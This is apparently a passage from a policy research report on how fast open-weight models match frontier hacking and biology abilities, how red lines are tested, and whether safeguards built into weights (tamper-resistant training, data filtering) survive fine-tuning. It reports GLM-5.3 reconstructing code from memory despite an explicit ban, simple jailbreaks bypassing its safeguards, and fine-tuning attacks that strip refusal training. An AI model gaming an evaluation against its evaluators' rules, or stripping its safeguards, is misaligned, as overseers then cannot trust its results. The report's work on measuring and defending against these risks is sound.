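| Epoch, general index, October 2025 | Best on each day since January 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch, general index, May 2026 | Best on each day since January 2026 | 4, or 6 by the strict test |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
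| Epoch, cybersecurity index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Most of the increase in open models' hacking lag between June and October in the table comes from the groups' use of different end dates. AISI and CAISI compare release dates, so they measure the lag up to the day the open model comes out. Epoch counted back from October, although Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, when GPT-5.4 was just over five months old and GPT-5.5 just under four. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was four to five months behind, about the same as GLM-5.2.

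The groups also test different things. Epoch built its cybersecurity index from about 15 benchmarks, mostly on constructing exploits, according to a jc-aiwiki summary of an earlier Epoch article. AISI's narrow tasks also include cryptography and reverse engineering. AISI's two figures suggest the lag is longer when a model has to work through a long attack, which is closer to what the red lines for autonomous hacking describe.

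These figures measure how long ago closed models first had the abilities that open models have now. Open models may take more or less time to match the newest closed models. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Two months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had the same kind of exploit-building ability as Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. GLM-5.3 still scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, but a model can cross a red line without matching the best closed model.

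### From the frontier to a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with the best open ones that fit on a single top gaming card. To decide which models fit, Epoch added up the memory needed for the weights at about 4 bits per parameter, 8,000 tokens of working text, and some overhead. By this estimate, a 24-gigabyte card has room for about 27 billion parameters and a 32-gigabyte card for about 40 billion. The weights of a 46-billion-parameter model would also fit on the smaller card, but they would leave almost no memory for running the model.

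Epoch fitted a straight line to the scores of the leading models in each group and measured the average distance between the lines.

| Test | What it measures | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the next two | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 |
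| LM Arena | Users' preferences between models' answers | 12.4 |

For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74 percent on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent.

Epoch's 6 to 12 months covers the full lag between the best closed models and models that run on a consumer graphics card, so it includes the time large open models take to match closed ones. Epoch measured that first lag at three months on its general index in the same year, which leaves roughly three to nine months for an ability to move from a large open model to a small one. The subtraction is only a guide, because the two studies used different tests and different rules for what counts as a match.

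These numbers are for 2025. Epoch's list of its research on open-weight models runs to late October 2026 and contains no newer edition of the study. None of the four measures covers hacking or weapons knowledge. Epoch took the scores from leaderboards and developers and did not run 4-bit copies on a gaming card, so the comparison does not account for any quality lost to quantization.

The May 2026 edition of Epoch's general index allows a rough check. OpenAI's closed o3, from April 2025, scored 147.3, and an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, from that July, scored 145.8. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, scored 144.9. It is the hosted version of a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, a size that fits on a 32-gigabyte card. Performance close to o3's therefore took about three months to reach a large open model and another seven to reach one that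 fits on a card, and the ten-month total is within Epoch's 2025 range. However, this is a single example, and the margins of error on the three scores overlap. The index lists the other obvious candidate, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, without a score.

### A projection for GLM-5.3

To run on a gaming card, GLM-5.3's abilities would have to fit into about 30 billion parameters instead of 753 billion, a 25-fold reduction. Puri's leaderboard data suggested that the size needed for a given score falls about tenfold a year. If that rate applied here, the wait would be:

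12 × log(753 ÷ 30) ÷ log(10) ≈ 17 months

Counting from August 2026, a model with GLM-5.3's abilities would run on a gaming card around the start of 2028. This projection uses two numbers, and Puri's rate comes from much weaker models.

The closest published forecast gives an earlier date. Epoch concluded in 2025 that the most advanced abilities become available for local use in under a year. GLM-5.3's hacking ability is about that of the closed frontier in March or April 2026. Adding Epoch's lag of 6 to 12 months, that ability would reach consumer hardware between September 2026 and April 2027, and the start of that window has already passed. AISI makes no forecast and says it is uncertain how the gap will change.

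The projected date may be too late because it counts all 753 billion of GLM-5.3's parameters. Epoch notes that a mixture-of-experts model performs worse than a dense model with the same total, so a dense model would need fewer parameters to match it. Developers use a rough rule of thumb to estimate the equivalent dense size, multiplying the total by the active parameters and taking the square root. For GLM-5.3 that gives about 174 billion, which is less than six times what the card can hold. The two Qwen models also imply faster shrinkage than Puri's data, since going from 235 to 35 billion parameters in seven months is a rate of about 26-fold a year.

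| Assumption | Reduction needed | Shrinkage per year | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic projection | 25-fold | 10-fold | 17 | January 2028 |
| 40 billion parameters on a 32-gigabyte card | 19-fold | 10-fold | 15 | November 2027 |
| GLM-5.3 counted as 174 billion dense parameters | 6-fold | 10-fold | 9 | May 2027 |
| Rate from the two Qwen models | 25-fold | 26-fold | 12 | August 2027 |
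| Half of Puri's rate | 25-fold | 5-fold | 24 | August 2028 |
| Less than a third of Puri's rate | 25-fold | 3-fold | 35 | July 2029 |

Better training could also bring the date forward. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stages after the main training run. Z.ai therefore raised the model's hacking ability in about two months without adding parameters. It is not yet known whether the same methods would improve a 30-billion-parameter model as much.

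### What could delay it

Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months. Such tuning could also distort Puri's rate. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with Epoch's warning, because people there vote on answers to their own questions, which are harder to prepare for than a fixed set of problems. Even on LM Arena, though, Epoch found that small models were catching up, gaining about 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

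Part of the past shrinkage came from training models on more data. Epoch found that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. Developers can't keep that up for long without running short of good text, although synthetic data from stronger models may make up some of the shortfall.

Facts may be harder to compress than skills. A model 25 times smaller than GLM-5.3 has much less room for obscure details. Epoch's 2025 data offer weak support for this. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scored 61 percent on GPQA-Diamond, almost the same as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which is about five times larger. On MMLU-Pro, which covers a wider range of subjects, Hunyuan-4B scored 52 percent and gpt-oss-20B scored 74. But an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1 scored 61 percent on GPQA-Diamond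 and 74 percent on MMLU-Pro, so a small model doesn't have to fall behind on broad knowledge. Differences in how Epoch's sources ran the tests could also explain some of the gap.

A user can make up for facts a small model lacks by giving it documents or letting it search the web. That should help most with hacking, where much of what the model needs is in code and manuals it can read. It would help less with practical laboratory knowledge that nobody has written down clearly. A small model may therefore reach a red line for hacking before one for biological weapons, though none of these lag studies compares the two.

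Performance on long tasks is the strongest reason to expect a delay. V4-Pro was further behind on AISI's simulated network than on the narrow tasks. If a large open model falls further behind when it has to carry out a long plan, a small one could fall behind even more. A model that fits on a consumer graphics card may well match GLM-5.3 on ordinary benchmarks during 2027 and still be unable to carry out the same attacks until 2028 or later.

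Long tasks also use up memory. Epoch estimates that 20,000 tokens of working text take about 15 gigabytes, compared with under 7 for the 8,000 tokens in its main calculation. By the same arithmetic, a 24-gigabyte card would have room for a model of only about 11 billion parameters, and a 32-gigabyte card for about 25 billion. Developers can reduce this memory use, so these model sizes are conservative estimates.

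Time is a smaller obstacle, and would not deter an attacker willing to leave a computer running for a few days. At 65 tokens a second, a dense 30-billion-parameter model would need almost 18 days to generate 100 million tokens, the limit for one of AISI's network runs. But much of that total is probably input, which the model processes much faster than it generates output, and a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters could generate it about ten times as quickly.

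Cheaper memory would bring the date forward. By Epoch's arithmetic, a 64-gigabyte card would hold a model of about 100 billion parameters, which at Puri's rate would cut the wait for a model at GLM-5.3's level from 17 months to less than 11. Memory prices could also rise, since AI data centres compete for the same supply of chips. Owners of the few very expensive desktops with enough memory for GLM-5.3 have been able to run it privately since Z.ai released the weights.

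## Tests of whether a released model has crossed a red line

The lags measure models against each other, but a red line is defined by what a single model can do or help a person do. A model five months behind the frontier could be on either side of the red line. To enforce the line, a regulator needs evidence about the model itself that can withstand a challenge from its developer.

Evaluators have three main ways to test whether a model has crossed a red line. In a capability test, they give the model a fixed set of tasks and score its answers. In an attack demonstration, they have it attempt a complete attack on real software. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare the two groups' performance. Capability tests are the quickest. Attack demonstrations suit the hacking red lines, which mostly concern what a model can do by itself. Uplift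 trials suit the biological red lines, which mostly concern what a beginner can do with a model's help.

### Why test scores can mislead

Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 depend heavily on the choice of test. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model scored 84.5 percent on the CyberGym benchmark, just ahead of Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test of building attacks, it completed 130 tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

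In CyberGym, the model gets a program's source code and a short description of a known flaw, and must reproduce it. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack, up to running the attacker's own code on the target. If a rule set the line at "as capable as Mythos 5", GLM-5.3 would be above the line on CyberGym but far below it on the other two tests.

A test's result also depends on how many tokens the evaluator lets the model use. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 tasks to estimate models' time horizons in hacking, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, so it would cross an eight-hour red line with the higher limit but not the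 lower one. People who run a model at home pay for little beyond electricity and can leave it working for days, so a test with a low token limit will probably understate what they can get from it.

Memorised answers cause the opposite error. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that evaluators had deliberately put into open-source code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Sometimes the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly banned reconstructing code from memory, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did it anyway. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code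 is already in the weights.

Irregular also ran 13 simulated attacks in which the model had to choose a route through a network and recover from its mistakes. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It is hard to say whether three out of 13 crosses a red line, because the policies describe abilities in words and someone has to decide what score corresponds to "many hardened, real-world critical systems".

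### Demonstrating a complete attack

Finding a flaw in a program is different from exploiting it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* concludes from public benchmarks that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits.

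Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 partly because of this ability, so the model is a useful reference point. In September, Fasano and colleagues compared it with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 built 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview built 56. Chance could easily produce a gap of six, so the two models were about equal on this test.

Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, depending on the technique, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

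Anthropic benefits from a finding that an open rival is dangerous, but Z.ai's own figures support the main result. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently.

Epoch AI's Firefox study used current software that people rely on every day. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users. During this "patch gap", an attacker can study a fix, work out the flaw it corrects and attack users who don't yet have the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 this task in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*.

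The model received a version of Firefox, basic tools and only the information that was public when that version came out. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then gave it no further help. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which ones mattered for security. To succeed, it had to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

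GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours of the 48 allowed. No provider's safeguards intervened, although the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

The $1,000 figure excludes most of the study's cost. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. Spread evenly, that is about $17,000 per version. An attacker starting from nothing would probably pay something in between.

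Six successes out of six is also a small sample. Even if the attempts had been independent, a true success rate of about 61 percent would produce six straight successes one time in 20. They weren't fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all used the same additional, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27.

Epoch spent around $100,000 on similar attempts against Google Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues don't regard that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), an article written by AI agents, says that the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 in Anthropic's tests. The two results need not conflict, because the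 difficulty of attacking a browser varies greatly with its version, which protections are switched on and how much information the model has about the flaw beforehand.

The result for Flash matters because Flash is closer to running on consumer hardware. jyn.dev's *A year to fix security*, a programmer's blog post, estimates that Flash could run on a desktop computer costing about $9,500. Without hacking scores for Flash, the post assumes they would be about the same as the full model's or slightly lower. A regulator could not safely assume this and would need to test each smaller variant separately.

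Mythos Preview had already done similar work. Anthropic gave it 18 recent Firefox security patches, and it built working exploits for eight. GLM-5.3 scored six out of six in Epoch's study, but it could choose whichever fix looked most promising in each version, whereas Anthropic counted success patch by patch.

The Firefox result is serious but does not fully meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a model to exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems. GLM-5.3 broke a hardened, widely used program without human help, and part of the attack relied on an unpublished flaw. But the model started from fixes that pointed to other flaws, and it failed on the only other browser Epoch tried.

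A developer can't easily dispute a successful demonstration, but the test is hard to repeat now that Mozilla has fixed the flaws. Evaluators can still run later models against the old versions, but those models may have been trained on descriptions of the attacks, so a success could again reflect memorisation.

### Can small models find what Mythos Preview found?

None of these demonstrations used a model that fits on a gaming card. The best-known tests of smaller models come from the security company AISLE. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described several old flaws the model had found in widely used software. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that AISLE gave the relevant code to small, cheap open-weight models, which recovered much of the same analysis.

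A post on the forum LessWrong, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, quotes the main results. All eight models, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters, detected the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Another model, with 5.1 billion active parameters, worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

The active parameter counts understate these models' size. They match those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which has about 21 billion parameters in total and needs roughly 11 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits, and gpt-oss-120B, which has about 117 billion and needs 59. The model behind the FreeBSD result would therefore fit on a gaming card, but the one behind the OpenBSD result would not.

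AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, which is a large part of the work of finding a flaw. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the models received hints and a description of the type of flaw to look for. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had to find the flaws in entire codebases.

Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 10,000 sections of code and one serious flaw. A model recognises the flaw 90 percent of the time when shown that section, but also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the harmless ones. It would do very well on a test that used only the flawed section. If it scanned the whole program, it would probably find the flaw, but somebody would have to pick it out from about 500 false alarms.

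*Needles and haystacks*, from the code-scanning company Semgrep, ranks an acceptable rate of false alarms as what matters most. One way to sort real flaws from false alarms is to try to build a working exploit for each suspected flaw, so a model that is bad at building exploits is also at a disadvantage in finding flaws. Semgrep gave its models less help than AISLE gave its own. It showed them a whole file, told them to find the vulnerability in it and ran each model eight times. The prompt still revealed that the file contained a vulnerability, and at least one of the open models, DeepSeek's R1, is far too large to run on a gaming card.

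AISLE responded to this objection with nano-analyzer, a program that scans an entire codebase without being told where to look. *System Over Model* says that the program found the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly, even with a model that has 3.6 billion active parameters. It also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. These are much better evidence that a small model can find flaws unaided, because nobody could have given hints about flaws that were still unknown. The scanning software supplies some of the skill, but AISLE released it publicly, so an attacker can download it too.

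Testing small models on Mythos Preview's discoveries also has a selection problem. Anthropic said in April that more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so it could not describe them. Outsiders could test small models only on the few flaws Anthropic had disclosed, which may not be typical.

A model crosses the hacking red lines only if it can both find serious flaws and build a complete attack. AISLE's work is good evidence that a laptop-sized model can help find such flaws, but it did not test whether one could build a complete attack. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models hunt the same cybersecurity bugs* also notes that the small-model studies do not rule out that Mythos Preview is better at building usable exploits.

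### The trial with 153 novices

A biological red line is harder to test, since nobody can ethically demonstrate a complete attack. Question sets can measure what a model knows, but a beginner also has to understand the answers and apply them with real equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do this.

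Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. From June to August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their plans in advance and finalized the statistical analysis before learning which group each participant was in. Most earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or had lasted only a short time.

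Four people in the AI group (about 5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group, a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

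The trial therefore rules out very large uplift but not moderate uplift. Because the groups were this size and so few people finished, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 22 percent. It would probably have missed a doubling in the number of beginners who can do this work, even though that would matter a great deal for security.

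The trial also tested only part of what a red line covers. Participants had a working laboratory and legitimate supplies, so it did not measure whether a model could help someone get materials or avoid detection. The "novices" in OpenAI's High threshold have a basic technical background and might make better use of a model's advice than complete beginners.

A null result with the models of mid-2025 is weak evidence about the closed models of late 2026, which are much more capable. It may be better evidence about current laptop models. If Epoch's lag of 6 to 12 months still holds, models that fit on a gaming card matched the best closed models of mid-2025 on general tests between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. A beginner using one of them would probably get no more help than Hong and colleagues' participants did, and perhaps less, because small models may know fewer obscure facts.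 By 2027, laptop models will be too capable for this argument to hold.

### How much one release adds

Even when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, its developer can reply that people could already do it without the model. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

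1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of the steps on its list for assessing marginal risk. In its own two examples, it judged the marginal risk from automated detection of software flaws to be low at the time, and that from fake sexual images to be considerable.

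Epoch's Firefox study provides much of what a new assessment of hacking would need. Skilled attackers could already exploit the patch gap, but few did because it took time and expertise. GLM-5.3 can do the work in under two days for about $1,000. Mozilla's main defence is to ship updates weekly. Ament and colleagues suggest that browser makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would remove much of the added risk for users who update promptly.

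An assessment should also count the benefits to defenders, whose size is disputed. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, published by The Next Web, reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

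The main objection to the framework is that small increments add up. Suppose each new open model raises attackers' chance of success by a tenth compared with the model before it. After ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was, yet each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little. This is partly because each model is compared with a previous one that was released on the same argument.

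A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's High threshold for biology, solves this because it counts gains from earlier models toward the total. But a regulator can't use it to judge whether blocking a particular release would help. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of disks, withholding another achieves little. Regulators should therefore use the fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed a red line and the current baseline to decide what to do about it.

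Some increments are large. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in July, and Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for its successor, GLM-5.3, in August. Even allowing for differences in how the two ran the test, an assessor could hardly have called the increase minor.

### Whether the evidence arrives in time

| Evidence | Time until the result was public |
|---|---|
| CAISI's capability tests of GLM-5.2 | About 3 weeks after release |
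| Anthropic's evaluation of GLM-5.3 | About 6 weeks after launch |
| Epoch's Firefox study of GLM-5.3 | About 11 weeks after launch |
| The novice biology trial | About 8 months after the trial began |

Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months. If the lag in biology is similar, and a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues began the day a closed model came out, its results would appear after an open model had caught up, and perhaps after a comparable model could run on a gaming graphics card. Researchers could save some time by publishing faster, but the laboratory work would still take weeks.

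Regulators could partly make up for the slowness of uplift trials by using them to calibrate faster tests. If a trial finds large uplift from a closed model, they can presume that any open model with similar scores on the relevant capability tests gives similar help, unless its developer shows otherwise. A finding of no uplift is less useful because it covers only models no more capable than the one in the trial.

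Even the fast tests can affect a release only if they start before it. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, which was 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. Z.ai then held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks for outside security checks, which is less time than CAISI needed for capability tests alone.

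## Experiments on building safeguards into the weights

The developer of a qualifying model can keep it closed or try to release it with safeguards that still work on someone else's computer. Most of the usual safeguards, such as account bans and output filters, stop working once the developer no longer runs the model.

Developers can train a finished model to decline dangerous requests, and this refusal training is copied with the model because it is part of the weights. But it mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes such training as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A little further training can undo it, sometimes by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that even training on harmless data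 made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard in the weights survives deliberate modification. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make undoing it take a lot of effort. Researchers usually measure that effort in training steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights based on a small batch of examples.

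### Making harmful training fail

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a model against simulated attackers. They used a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which fits on almost any laptop at 4 bits. Their method, TAR, starts with an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's internal response to text on a hazardous subject. This safeguard is easy to remove by itself, so TAR then strengthens it by repeating a loop 750 times:

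1. Copy the model and attack the copy with 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning.
2. Measure how well the attacked copy predicts hazardous text.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would work less well.
4. In the same adjustment, correct for any damage to the model's handling of ordinary text.

The training tries to make this total as small as possible:

total loss = a × (loss after the simulated attacks) + b × (loss on ordinary text)

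The weights a and b set the balance between resistance and usefulness. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set a to 4 and b to 1. Their results depended heavily on how they defined the first loss. When they trained the model to make the attacker's predictions as wrong as possible, the attacker struggled for a few steps and then recovered. Training the model to leave the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next word worked much better.

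They tested the result on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but not itself hazardous. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. The last two rows of the table give scores on a general knowledge test that leaves out the restricted subject.

| Percent correct | Biology | Chemistry | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, original model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
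| WMDP, with TAR, before attack | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| WMDP, with TAR, average after attacks | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| General knowledge, original model | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge, with TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

The averages cover up to 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Under the same attacks, the biology score rose back to 61.3 percent with the best of the older defences. These results were the first strong evidence that tamper resistance was possible. But an average over attacks overstates the protection, because a real attacker keeps the attempt that worked and discards the rest.

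In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran three attacks from the original study five times each, with some randomness. The best run of each attack scored above 60 percent on the biology questions, close to the undefended model's score. An earlier release of the TAR model scored above 45 percent with no further training, simply because they formatted the questions differently. TAR's developers had by then found a fault in their training data, and the corrected release did not have that weakness.

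The corrected release had a worse problem. It scored 4.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 percent for the original model, and often answered harmless biology questions with gibberish. Few people would download it when the undefended original is available for free.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers describe safeguards the way manufacturers rate safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim about a model would be far more useful to a regulator than the word "tamper-resistant", because it would specify how much effort the safeguard can withstand and from whom.

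Hossain and colleagues built a standard test of this sort. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and tried 40 settings for each combination. They kept the setting that did the most harm while lowering the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Every model ended above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully it helps with harmful requests. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended, but the defended model scored 18 percent on the general test before any tampering, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model.

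Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In a smaller trial, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, about the largest size that fits comfortably on a gaming card, reached 0.86. Some defences did better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2 percent of the data was harmful. One of them, with carefully tuned settings, cut the harm score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could protect a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes without checking every file, but it would not stop someone who wants to remove the safeguard.

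A model that resisted all harmful fine-tuning could still be unsafe. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts or internal signals, which takes far fewer resources than retraining it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered dangerous biology out of the training data so that the model never learned it. Their filter first searches each document for terms that are common in papers on dangerous biology. About 92 percent of the documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training data. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then reads the rest and decides which to discard. The strictest version of the filter skips this second stage and discards every flagged document, including a lot of harmless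 biology.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. When the models trained on filtered data had to judge each possible answer to a WMDP biology question without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subjects, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid "circuit breaking", which disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous subjects, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

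Ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, though, and a forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at roughly $200. The text was much more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made research collection of 24,453 documents, whose creators had spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. An attacker would have to assemble material that is actually dangerous, which O'Brien and colleagues think could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take expert help. This would stop most lone beginners but not a well-funded group. Only one attacker has to succeed, because modified copies circulate as easily as originals.

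The 10,000-step figure also calls for caution because it comes from the team that built the defence. Hossain and colleagues note that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that outside testers have confirmed at most several hundred. Their own benchmark did not include models trained on filtered data, so it neither supports nor contradicts O'Brien and colleagues' result.

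The filter clearly fails when the missing information is supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models did well because, although they lacked the facts, they could still use the ones in the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence the researchers tried withstood supplied text combined with further training.

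O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little for a person who can find the right document, because that person could simply read it. This is convincing for a single abstract, but less so for a pile of technical papers that a beginner would need the model to explain.

### Filtering at larger scale

The models in these experiments were weak, even for their size, and a stronger model might work out missing facts from related material. The best evidence on this comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which used medicine as a harmless stand-in. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared a filter that removes whole documents with one that removes only the medical words and passages within them.

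Both filters became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with the finer filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. The model trained with the document filter matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. The finer filter also did less damage to neighbouring subjects such as biology. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, and they showed no noticeable loss elsewhere.

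This is encouraging, but a 30-billion-parameter model is 17 times larger than the largest one Rathi and Radford trained. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters. A larger model is also better at using documents that a user supplies, and filtering doesn't change that.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* names the computation required as the main limitation of safeguards that developers build in during training. The filter itself adds little. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. The amount of computation for filtering depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model trained on it, so for a dense model with 30 billion parameters the share would fall to about 0.2 percent. At the prices used earlier for compute thresholds, that is less than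 $10,000 out of $4.5 million. Mistakes are far more expensive, because if the developer finds a gap in the filter after training, the only complete repair is to train the model again.

Distillation can also undo data filtering, because a student model can learn the removed material from an unfiltered teacher's output. A developer would have to screen that output as carefully as the web pages.

### Models trained on genomes

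Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. They are small compared with general models, so hardware is less of an obstacle. The largest version of Evo 2, a genome model developed under the Arc Institute's lead, has 40 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 20 gigabytes.

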